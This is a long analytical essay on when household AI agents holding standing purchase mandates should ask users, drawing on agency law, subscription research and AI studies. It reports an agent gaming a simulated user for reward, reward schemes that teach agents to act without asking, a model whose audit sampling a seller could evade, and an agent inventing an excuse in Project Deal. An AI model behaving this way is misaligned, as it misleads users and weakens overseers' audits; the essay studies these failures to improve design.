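Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent's actual authority ends as the two sides have agreed, for example on an expiry date. It also ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". Authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes when it acts, so the agent must still have authority at the time of each later charge, and approval given in March may not cover a charge made in October.

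If courts apply this rule to software, an agent that knows about the early shift probably loses its authority to leave the car half charged on work mornings. An agent with no evidence of a change keeps that authority, even if the user has privately changed their mind. The rule therefore protects users only when the agent has evidence that their wishes have changed.

When a person permanently loses mental capacity, the agent's authority ends only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. This rule gives limited help to users who can no longer manage their affairs, since an agent could go on making deals for months for someone with dementia.

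The rule on waiving conflicts of interest limits advance consent to a specified type of transaction, which makes it a useful analogy for offers that change but keep the same label. Similarly, a user's consent to delay charging their car shouldn't cover selling power from its battery, even if the power company calls both "late charging".

### What silence proves

Users rarely say when they have changed their minds. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment card records to estimate how long people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer want. When a bank replaces a card, the customer usually has to give each subscription service the new details, and so has to decide whether to keep a subscription that would otherwise have renewed automatically.

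The economists followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by 2 percentage points in ordinary months and by 8 points a month around a card replacement. Spending on petrol and groceries recovered fully after the replacement, which suggests that most customers had not moved to another card.

Einav and colleagues assumed that subscribers compare a service's value with its price only in some months, and must do so when they get a new card. They estimated that a subscriber had an 18% chance of paying attention in a given month on average, ranging from about 4% to 50% across the services, and that inattention increased sellers' revenue by an average of 87%. An alternative model, in which everyone pays attention but cancelling takes effort, fits the data almost as well and gives an increase of 120%. The data can't distinguish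 between the two explanations, but the economists think inattention matters more.

If subscribers have an 18% chance of reconsidering each month, one who wants to leave has about a 30% chance of going six months without doing so. For the service with the least attentive subscribers, the chance is 76%. Six months without a complaint is therefore weak evidence that a user still agrees.

It is probably weaker still for a grocery agent, because a pasta swap is harder to spot than a subscription. But telling an agent to stop takes one sentence, so the effort of cancelling should matter less.

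Some people who let a subscription lapse do want it. About 20% of the accounts that left a service for at least two months came back within the study's 25 months. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, Strulov-Shlain agrees that many subscribers would not sign up again if a service cancelled their subscriptions, but argues that how bad this is depends on why they don't cancel.

### How often to ask again

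Suppose late charging no longer suits the household, and each of 20 late charges a month leaves it 40 cents worse off. The outdated mandate then costs the household m = $8 a month. Suppose also that the household's wishes change at a rate of h = 0.02 a month, about a 2% chance each month, and that asking whether to continue takes k = $2 worth of attention.

If the agent checks every T months, the checks cost k/T a month. The chance of a change between two checks is about hT. On average the change comes halfway through, so the mandate stays outdated for T/2 months and loses mT/2. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of hmT²/2 per interval, or hmT/2 a month. The average monthly cost is therefore

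k/T + hmT/2

Its slope, −k/T² + hm/2, is zero at T = √(2k/(hm)). With the numbers above, T is √(4/0.16), or 5 months.

| Months between checks | Checks, per month | Outdated deals, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $0.08 | $2.08 |
| 3 | $0.67 | $0.24 | $0.91 |
| 5 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| 8 | $0.25 | $0.64 | $0.89 |
| 12 | $0.17 | $0.96 | $1.13 |

Any interval from three to eight months is nearly as good as five. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the monthly loss from an outdated mandate, so if that loss were four times as large, at $32, the best interval would only halve.

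The rate h is hard to estimate. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing everyday tasks to AI, calls for long-term studies of whether people keep the same limits after living with an agent. The survey data from Li and colleagues allow a rough guess. In the events that changed preferences, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved, so any one rating moved that far in about 8% of all events. A rate of 2% a month would then mean about three relevant events a year.

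The approximation works while hT is small. With these numbers, the exact answer is about 5.2 months. The approximation fails when wishes change quickly. If h were 50% a month, m were $1 and k were $3, the formula would suggest a check every three and a half months. But each check would keep the mandate right for only two months on average, which saves $2, so no check would be worthwhile and the user would be better off without the mandate.

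The formula also assumes that the user never notices an outdated mandate between checks. If they notice at a rate of 0.18 a month, the average in the subscription study, the best interval rises to about eight months, and checking saves only about 15 cents a month compared with never checking. At the lowest rate in the study, 0.045, the best interval is just under six months, and checking saves about $1.70 a month. Regular checks are therefore most useful for deals the user can't see.

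Careless answers shorten the best interval between questions. It falls to about three months if users catch an outdated mandate only half the time when asked, because the mandate then stays in force longer. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that asking more often makes users more careless.

Finally, the calculation treats the harm as gradual. If someone in the household develops a nut allergy, the first jar with nuts in it may do serious harm, and no reasonable interval between checks would prevent it.

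### Expiry, events and overrides

The simplest design is a fixed expiry date, after which the mandate ends unless the user renews it. Einav and colleagues estimate that making subscribers choose actively every six months would remove 45% to 48% of the extra revenue sellers earn from subscribers' inertia. But satisfied users who ignore the renewal request would also lose their deals.

Suppose 100 users reach the five-month check, ten of them no longer want late charging, and 30% of each group don't answer. If silence ends the mandate, 27 users lose deals they wanted and three escape deals they didn't. Expiry is better in total only if an outdated mandate loses more than nine times what a wanted one gains. That is unlikely for late charging but plausible for data sharing. If a check goes unanswered, the agent could therefore keep charging the car late, provided it has no sign of a change, but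 should stop sharing data. (These users did once agree to late charging, unlike people whom a utility enrolls by default.)

Letting a permission expire after disuse interrupts fewer people. Amazon's auto-buy requests already lapse after six months at most, and Einav and colleagues suggest that firms selling digital goods could be required to ask for renewal when an account has been dormant for some time. This would end a forgotten permission to buy clothes, but not one to buy pasta, which the agent uses every week even if the user never thinks about it. For frequent deals, the agent should instead count the time since the user last answered a question or opened a digest.

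The agent can also ask after an event, such as a move or a new job. If the next scheduled check is two and a half months away, asking about late charging after the event can save up to $20, so a question that costs $2 is worthwhile if the chance of a change is above 10%. The survey data suggest that this chance is about 8% for a single preference and 17.5% for a group of related ones. The agent should therefore ask when an event affects several kinds of deal, and cover them all in one question.

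When a user mentions a life event that may have changed their preferences, the agent should ask about the new preference instead of inferring it. Li and colleagues built a test in which simulated users mention life events over six months of conversation without stating how their preferences have changed. All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 28.5% and 63.5% of a sample of 200 questions correctly. Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points.

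The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. Still, the answers could usually be inferred, since a majority of three human readers picked the intended new preference on 87% of 60 sampled questions. Many of the preferences concern conversation style, not shopping.

Better memory alone may not stop an agent from acting on outdated preferences. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the system that tracked changes best still used an outdated preference 25.7% of the time. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one user whose dietary preferences change, and finds that when memory retrieves the records most similar to a request, it has no way to rank old ones lower. An agent could therefore retrieve a two-year-old preference for peanut sauce because it matches the word "sauce".

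The agent can also look for changes in overrides and returns. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, show why it needs this kind of feedback. Simulated users taught agents their preferences and then changed them. An agent that only asked questions before acting became confident in its notes and stopped asking. The table gives success rates after the change:

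| Agent | Household robot tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the robot tasks, confident but outdated notes were worse than none. Liang and colleagues also prove that when an agent sees no ambiguity and gets no corrections, its expected errors grow in proportion to the number of tasks. With corrections, the agent can limit its errors to about one per change in the user's wishes. But the proof assumes the user corrects the first error. If users object to only about 6% of errors, as cardholders did in the fraud case, the agent will make about 17 errors per change.

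Suppose a satisfied user overrides 4% of late charges, and a dissatisfied user, whose wishes have changed, overrides 25%. If the agent checks with the user whenever a batch of ten charges includes two or more overrides, it will question 76% of dissatisfied users and 6% of satisfied ones per batch. At 20 charges a month, a satisfied user gets a needless question about once every nine months, which seems acceptable. But if a dissatisfied user overrides only 1% of pasta swaps, the same rule catches fewer than one in 200 such users per batch.

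A household could therefore rely mainly on overrides and events for late charging, with a scheduled check perhaps every eight months. Pasta swaps need the scheduled check more, and a permission to share data should expire.

### When the agent changes what the user wants

An agent's choices can also change what the user wants. If the agent buys own-brand pasta for a year, the household may come to prefer it. Whether the agent has served the user well then depends on whether it is judged by the earlier preference or the new one.

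*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes. He scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later showing at +100. An AI that maximises his total score will therefore convert him if there are more than two rounds. An AI that uses only Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts as a sceptic, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one.

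Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which preferences should count. Each either permitted influence that the person might not want or made the AI too cautious to be much use. They doubt that a perfect rule exists, but note that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

Being assigned to an AI can change what people choose later. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human next time, even if they had not picked the AI themselves. In the laboratory experiments, they made this choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief, and emotional support is very different from small recurring purchases. But a provider that scores its agent on how rarely users override it has a reason to want users to get used to whatever the agent buys.

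Learning from accepted deals makes this worse. Suppose the user has approved eight of ten own-brand swaps, so the agent puts the chance of approval at 80%. It then makes 40 swaps without asking, hears nothing and counts each as a yes, which raises its estimate to 48 out of 50, or 96%. But a user who disliked a substitute pasta might well have stayed silent. The agent has learned very little, but its higher confidence makes it less likely to ask. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes the same kind of loop, in which an agent's output goes into its memory and small errors compound.

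The agent should therefore learn mainly from answers, overrides, returns and what users buy for themselves. It should give a silent deal weight only in proportion to the chance that an unhappy user would have objected. It could also buy the old pasta once in every 20 orders, which gives up about 2 cents an order and reminds the household what it used to eat. (Random questions, a tool for auditing, would also break the loop.)

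### Whether the agent has to watch the user

One objection is that an agent can spot a new baby or a lost job only by watching the user closely. It might read messages, track locations or infer a pregnancy from shopping. Krier, who wants a personal agent to adapt as its user changes, considers the privacy problems solvable with techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. These techniques can limit what other people's agents learn, but they help less if the user doesn't want their own agent, or its provider, to know.

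For most small deals, closely monitoring the user for changed wishes isn't worth much. With a check every five months, the checks and the late charging the household no longer wants together cost about 80 cents a month. A monitor that noticed every change at once could save no more than that, and few people would let software read their messages to save less than $10 a year. Monitoring may also fail to reveal changes, since the models in the *HorizonBench* test often missed them even with six months of conversation.

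An agent can get most of the benefit of tracking a user's changing wishes from information it already has, such as overrides, returns and what the user tells it directly. At setup, it can list the few changes worth telling it about, such as a new allergy, a new address or a different work schedule. When it asks a question, it should ask about the deal and not the reason for the change. For example, "Are you expecting a baby?" could reveal something private on a tablet the whole family uses, so the agent should ask "Do you still want the car to charge after 2 a.m.?" instead.

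## Training an agent to escalate at the right point

A household agent built on an existing language model inherits that model's tendency to ask or to act, which may be far from the threshold the household needs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the threshold formula for a single offer, measured this tendency in eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families.

The tasks came from records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate more highly. After each prediction, the model saw its own answer and chose whether to act on it or refer the case to a person. The film task is the closest to shopping because it depends on one person's taste.

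### Separating caution from confidence

A model that escalates constantly may assign its predictions a low probability of being correct, or it may assign a high one and still require near certainty before it acts. The first problem calls for better probability estimates, and the second for a lower threshold. To tell the two apart, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models an accuracy signal, a sentence based on a simple statistical model of the records. It might state that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Since every model got the same figure, the remaining differences in how often they escalated should mostly reflect how much certainty each required before acting.

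The researchers then estimated the signaled accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was over 100%, so the fitted line predicts that they would escalate more than half the time even at a signaled accuracy of 100%. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model was more cautious than its smaller relative.

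If a question costs $1, the threshold formula supports switching from asking to acting at 53% when the possible loss is about $2, and at 91% when it is about $11. For a curry sauce with a possible loss of $6, the threshold is 83%, so an agent like GPT-5-mini, which switches at 53%, would buy too often without asking, and one like GPT-5-nano, which switches at 91%, would ask too often.

These thresholds aren't exactly errors, because this part of the experiment didn't specify how bad a mistake would be. Each model in effect made its own assumption. A household agent whose only instruction is "handle small deals for me" has to do the same.

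The researchers measured confidence by removing the signal. If a model escalates 30% of the time without a signal, and also 30% of the time when the signal puts its accuracy at 85%, it presumably believes that it is right about 85% of the time. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

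The individual estimates are rough because the method is indirect and some models' escalation rates went both up and down as the stated accuracy increased. The averages also obscured large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the 78% it achieved, but was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments.

Confidence didn't predict caution either. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy but was still one of the two most cautious models. A developer therefore has to measure both, and do so again after switching models, even within the same family. All eight models are now well behind the best, so their numbers matter less than the method.

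### Stating the costs and working through them

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong action would cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the threshold at 75%. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the stated accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above.

| Correct decisions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
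| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen3.5-9B much. When it could reason at length without knowing the costs, its predictions improved, but it escalated less and so acted too often. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let anyone turn its reasoning off completely. Even with both changes, Qwen3.5-9B got about one decision in five wrong and GPT-5-mini about one in eight, although each decision required only a comparison that takes one multiplication.

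Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) did better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the signal, calculated the error rate, multiplied it by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The examples covered three of the tasks and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made the correct decision nearly 100% of the time, including on the film task, which it hadn't seen in training, because it had learned a calculation that worked for any task with a signal.

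Without the signal, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still followed the steps and got the arithmetic right, but it made up the accuracy figure, which was usually between 75% and 85% and generally too high. At a cost ratio of 50, this hardly matters, because the threshold is 98% and the model asks if its figure is anywhere in that range. At a ratio of 2, it acts on any figure in that range. But at a ratio of 4, the invented figures are at or just above the threshold, and only 48% to 68% of decisions were correct.

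Household deals often fall in this difficult range. If a question costs $1 and a bad swap loses $4, the agent should ask if its true accuracy is 70% but act without asking if it is 80%.

### The number a household agent lacks

In the experiment, the signal came from recorded decisions with known outcomes, including more than 119,000 hotel bookings. A household that answers eight questions a month, split evenly among four kinds of deal, gives only 20 answers about each kind in ten months. If the agent's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too large to show whether the accuracy is above or below 75%. The household's wishes may also change during those ten months.

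A provider can get a better figure by combining many users' answers. It could tell the agent that 91% of users who were offered a certain pasta swap accepted it, much as the signal gave the approval rate for applicants with good credit scores. But an average over all users is badly wrong for the household with a peanut allergy. The provider would need a separate figure for households that avoid peanuts, and dividing users into smaller groups leaves fewer answers for calculating each figure.

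An agent can also do without true probabilities if it can rank offers by how doubtful they are. *LEASH* (2026) does this with a weaker computer-operating agent that hands difficult tasks to a stronger one. It uses uncertainty scores only to rank cases, so it sets its thresholds to escalate a chosen share of a reference set of tasks. A household agent could ask about the most doubtful 8 of every 100 offers. It should first multiply the doubt by the possible loss, or it will ask about a 40-cent pasta swap before a $20 mistake. A fixed share also can't adjust to an unusual month, when 20 offers might be worth asking about, or none.

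### Where the examples come from

Training requires examples of offers paired with what the user actually wanted. The agent can collect some quickly by interviewing the user at setup. It might present a dozen invented offers, including some close calls, and ask which the user would accept. The close calls matter because easy cases reveal little about where the user's threshold lies. But people don't always act as they predict. Someone may reject a cheaper pasta in the interview and then not mind eating it.

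Answers to real questions are better evidence, but only about the kinds of offer the agent already doubts. If it never asks about pasta, no answer can show that it is wrong about pasta. A hurried "yes" is a poor example to learn from, as well as poor protection, because the person may not have considered the offer.

Returns and cancellations are strong evidence that a deal was bad, unless the cause was unrelated to the deal, such as a broken jar. But they are rare for cheap goods, and few people return opened food, so the lack of a return, like silence, is little evidence that the deal was good.

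More labelled examples give better probability estimates. Shaikh proves an upper limit on the extra cost of using estimated probabilities, and this limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled examples. Halving it therefore takes four times as many examples, which is another reason to start from data shared across users and then adjust for each household.

### Why the best outcome can teach the wrong lesson

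Even a developer who knows exactly what users wanted can easily train an agent never to ask. Suppose an agent is offered ten sauces, each with a 90% chance of suiting the user, a gain of $1.50 if it does and a loss of $20 if it doesn't. For the nine that suit, accepting without asking gains $1.50, while asking first gains only 50 cents because the question costs $1. For the tenth, refusing without asking is best. Asking is never the best choice in hindsight, because the answer is already known.

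If the developer trains the agent on the best action for each sauce, the examples will contain nine acceptances, one refusal and no questions. But the agent can't tell which sauce to refuse. Accepting all ten loses an average of 65 cents per sauce, while asking about all ten gains an average of 35 cents. The developer should therefore compare the average result of each action across offers that look the same to the agent.

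In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) dealt with the same problem in a question-answering system at Google. One language model played a user with an ambiguous question, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville had won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. A second model, the assistant, could answer, list several possible answers or ask what the user meant. The assistant sometimes scored well through a lucky guess, so the researchers averaged the score of each sequence of actions over all the possible meanings. They then found the best sequence and trained the assistant on good conversations that followed it. They repeated this process three times.

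A version trained only on the model's best direct answers asked for clarification in 9% of conversations on the ambiguous questions in one of the two tests, compared with 67% for the untrained model. The untrained model asked far too often, so some reduction was an improvement. But the version trained with averaged scores asked 40% of the time and gave more accurate answers than either.

### One agent for users with different attention costs

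Answering an agent's question might take attention worth 20 cents to a user who enjoys comparing sauces and $3 to one with a newborn baby. Training a separate agent for each user would be wasteful, and neither user would provide enough examples to train on.

Berant and colleagues instead trained a single model with varying penalties for asking a question, and included the penalty in its input. The score was the answer's accuracy, from 0 to 100, minus the penalty for any question and a penalty for each word. On the ambiguity test, the trained model asked in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for questions, 43% when the penalty was 2 points and 18% when it was 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Without such training, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty rose, while Gemini 3 Flash asked less often.

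The trained model was worse at choosing which questions to drop. When the penalty for asking rose from 0 to 20, it made the right change in only 45% of the cases where the best choice had changed, and 62% in a second test with financial documents. A household agent could ask the right number of questions but about the wrong deals.

Another option is to train a model only to estimate the chance that the user wants a deal, and let ordinary code compare the options using that user's attention cost. This seems better for small deals. The arithmetic is trivial for code, the model doesn't need retraining when the attention cost changes, and the fine-tuned Qwen model failed because of its estimates rather than its arithmetic. Training on whole conversations still helps with wording, since Berant and colleagues found that their model also learned to ask better questions.

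The agent needs an estimate of how much a question burdens each user. Berant and colleagues leave the question of how to infer this from behaviour to future work. A slow reply may mean that the user was busy, found the question hard, or was away from the phone. It would be simpler to let the user choose between "ask me rarely", "ask me sometimes" and "ask me often". The designer could then assign each setting a penalty for asking, and reduce it when the user is already looking at the app.

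### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold accounts for how reliable the agent is, but not for which cases the user judges reliably. Researchers address this with a method called learning to defer. As Shaikh describes it, the system passes some cases to an outside expert and is trained jointly to make predictions and to choose which cases to pass on.

Each training example includes the right answer and the expert's answer. Training lowers a total penalty, which counts the system's mistakes on the cases it keeps. When the system passes a case to the expert, the penalty instead counts any mistake the expert makes, plus a set amount for the expert's time.

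Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time about which sauces the household will like and about whether the car needs a full battery. The user is right 95% of the time about sauces but only 70% about the battery, because they forget to check the calendar. Either mistake costs $20, and asking the user costs $1.

| | Agent decides | User decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sauce | $4 | $2 |
| Battery | $4 | $7 |

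The figures are expected losses, including the loss from asking the user a question. The agent should refer the sauce decision to the user and make the battery decision itself, although it is equally confident about both. Training the two parts together also lets the agent concentrate on the cases it will decide itself. If the user wants to choose every birthday present personally, the agent doesn't have to become good at predicting presents.

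The method is hard to use in a household because the user's answer is normally the developer's only record of the right answer. An agent trained on such data would learn to treat the user as always right. To learn where the user makes mistakes, the developer needs better evidence for some offers, such as a second answer the user gives after reading the full details, or a later return of the item.

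Coding is an easier case because a developer can run a program to see whether it works, whereas there is no comparable test for whether someone will like a curry sauce. In Shaikh's first test with real models, a small coding model passed difficult tasks to a larger one. For the same total cost, handing over partway through worked better than waiting for a finished answer and then deciding whether to redo it.

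### Rewards that teach too few questions or too many

Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which software scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the agent gets one point for every deal closed, accepting a deal without asking the user always earns the point, while asking first earns it only if the user agrees. The agent will therefore learn to accept every deal without asking, however large the possible loss.

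Scoring the agent by the user's approval has a similar effect. Users notice interruptions and may find them annoying, but they often miss an unwanted pasta swap. Suppose users notice one bad deal in 17, and the developer subtracts the full $20 for each one they notice. If an offer has a 10% chance of being bad, accepting it silently carries an expected penalty of about 12 cents for the agent but an expected loss of $2 for the household. The agent therefore won't ask a question that costs $1, even though asking would be worthwhile. Rewarding a high approval rate on the questions is no better, since the easiest way to raise that rate is to ask about deals the user is certain to want.

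A developer might respond by punishing complaints heavily. Suppose each closed deal earns 1 point, each complaint loses 50, and questions are free. If the user wants the deal with probability p, and users notice and complain about a share d of unwanted deals, accepting an offer earns 1 − 50(1 − p)d on average and asking earns p. Accepting therefore earns (1 − p)(1 − 50d) more than asking. To maximize its score, the agent should ask about every uncertain offer if d is above 2% and about none if d is below 2%, regardless of how confident it is or how much the user could lose.

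The next table applies these scores to two sauces that each have a 90% chance of suiting the user:

| What the score counts | Possible loss of $6 | Possible loss of $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed deals | Accept | Accept |
| Closed deals and complaints, if users notice 25% of bad deals | Ask | Ask |
| Closed deals and complaints, if users notice 1% of bad deals | Accept | Accept |
| The household's gain minus attention | Accept | Ask |

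With the complaint penalty, the agent asks far too often about deals whose effects people notice, such as a cold room, and far too rarely about other deals.

Only the last score leads to the right decision on both sauces. It adds g for a good deal and subtracts L for a bad one and c for every question. It also has to cover a long enough period, or the agent will never learn to ask questions that become worthwhile only over many deals, such as the one about own-brand pasta.

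In real use, the developer still can't see the losses that users miss. Dividing each observed loss by the chance of noticing it corrects the average, so a $20 loss that users notice 5% of the time would count as $400. But most of these losses would still count as zero and a few as $400, and the agent would need a very large number of deals to learn from such erratic scores.

### Practising on simulated users

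A simulated user avoids this problem because the developer decides in advance what that user wants, so the developer can correctly score a deal the agent makes without asking. Simulation has become a common way to train models to ask questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), for example, first trains a model to imitate selected conversations, then trains it against GPT-4o, which plays the user and is given the user's exact intent.

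An agent trained with a helpful simulated user can learn to exploit it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that earned reward when answers told it more about the user's goal. The agent learned to ask whether the user would like to provide any more information. The simulated user responded by revealing the next part of its instructions, so the agent scored well without working out what it needed to know. This approach failed in harder situations that called for precise questions, and the conversations became repetitive. The researchers then trained the agent with a stricter simulated user.

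In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the simulated user replies "That is irrelevant" to any question its background information can't answer. A simulated household user should also get tired, approve some offers without reading them, and occasionally not know what it wants. Otherwise the agent will learn to expect better answers than people give, and will ask too often. Even a realistic simulation would only reproduce the developer's assumptions about how people behave, so the agent would still need to be adjusted using real people's answers.

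### What OpenAI's written guidance asks for

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, and train them accordingly. OpenAI publishes its guidelines in the Model Spec. In September 2025, it added a principle that an agent should act within an agreed scope of autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare this scope to a consultant's agreed scope of work.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* required an agent's scope to cover which goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including spending, and when it must pause for approval. The agent could not exceed this scope even when doing so seemed to be in the user's interest, and the scope had to expire unless the user confirmed a new one. In its example, an agent planning a business trip to London confirms a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking anything. A standing mandate for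 groceries could have the same fields, with a smaller budget and a time limit of several months.

The same version warned that if the scope was too narrow, repeated confirmations of trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". It also told models to assume that users have roughly the preferences of an average, reasonable person, and so to avoid trivial questions. That default is sensible for buying pasta if the agent knows about any allergies. When a user's goals were unclear, the agent was to limit any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. None of these rules set a threshold, so a model could follow all of them and still ask about too many 80-cent deals or too few.

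OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then. The version of October 29, 2026, is organised around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A new subsection explains how a model should use memories and other context to judge what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). An agent that does this could ask fewer needless questions, but old memories can also mislead it.

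Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That weakness would matter a great deal for escalation, because an example in which an agent asks before deleting someone's email, or buys the usual milk without asking, is consistent with almost any threshold. A developer needs examples close to the threshold, such as two sauces that differ only in whether a mistake would lose $6 or $20.

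Written guidance also doesn't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, and acknowledges that training can lag behind it or accidentally teach a model something that conflicts with it. A model may also do the right thing in training for the wrong reason, and behave differently in a new situation. For example, if every sauce in its training examples had "peanut" in the product name, an agent might learn to check only the name, and buy without asking when peanuts appear only in the ingredients.

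## Auditing the deals nobody looked at

An agent that checks only product names for peanuts will seem reliable until somebody reads an ingredient label. Nobody reviewed the deals it should have escalated but didn't, so neither the user nor the provider can count them from ordinary records.

Suppose the household's agent handles 500 offers in five months. It accepts 400 and refuses 60 without asking, and asks the user about the other 40. If the user would have refused 20 of the 400 accepted deals, the true error rate among them is 5%. But if the user objects to only 6% of those 20, as cardholders did with small fraudulent charges, the provider gets about one complaint and could easily put the error rate at 0.25%. A 90% approval rate on the 40 questions wouldn't correct that estimate, because it covers only offers the agent already doubted and doesn't measure how well the agent handled the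 other 460.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds five. Judging by the biopsies alone, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if, within each group, the people without biopsies have cancer at the same rate as the people with them, then about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan caught only 57%. The deals a household agent asks about are like the abnormal scans, because they are the ones somebody checks.

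### A market without sign-off

People can overlook a poor deal even when they examine the results. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings. Claude, the company's model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent had $100 to spend and haggled in the company's chat system without asking anyone to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

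Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, and their deals never took effect. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

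The participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. These participants could see the results of all four markets, whereas a household with one agent sees only one result and would find a bad price even harder to spot.

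A price comparison wouldn't find every error, though. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The purchase presumably suited his tastes, but the short interview hadn't covered what he had at home. He would almost certainly notice a second snowboard, but a smaller duplicate, such as a jar of cumin, can go unnoticed for months.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the model, and they were spending the company's money. Both models are now well behind the best. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. It covered fairness and satisfaction, so it doesn't show how many deals people would have refused.

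### Five steps of an audit

To find that number, somebody has to check deals that gave no sign of trouble. An audit of a household agent could work like this:

1. Before it acts on an offer, the agent logs the offer, the clause of the mandate it relies on, its confidence that the user would agree, and the alternatives it considered.
2. Ordinary code draws a random sample of the silent acceptances and another of the silent refusals.
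3. The user sees the sampled offers in a digest and marks the ones the agent got wrong.
4. The provider calculates the share of accepted deals that the user would have refused, and the share of refused deals that the user would have accepted.
5. The provider compares the user's answers with the logged confidence and traces each error to a clause. If the user wanted only 70% of the deals that the agent put at 90%, its calibration is poor.

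Software should copy facts such as the price and ingredients straight from the shop's data, because an agent's own account may be wrong. In Project Deal, one agent made up a move into a new home to explain a late reply.

The agent shouldn't choose which deals to audit either. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to a person at random. GPT-6 Sol chose 9 of 1,008, close to the target, but its choices depended on the requests' ID numbers. It picked five of the six requests whose IDs were in the lowest 1% of the possible range. In a second batch, it picked 17 of 18 such requests and none of the other 990. A seller who knew this and controlled the order numbers could keep its deals out of the audit.

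The other three models chose between zero and four requests. But when software supplied a random number with each request, each of the four models followed it at least 1,004 times out of 1,008. The software has to draw the number anyway, so it may as well choose which deal to audit.

### What a sample of 60 can show

Suppose the user reviews 60 of the 400 accepted deals and objects to none. The agent may still have made some bad ones. If 5% of its deals were bad, a random sample of 60 would have about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of containing none of them.

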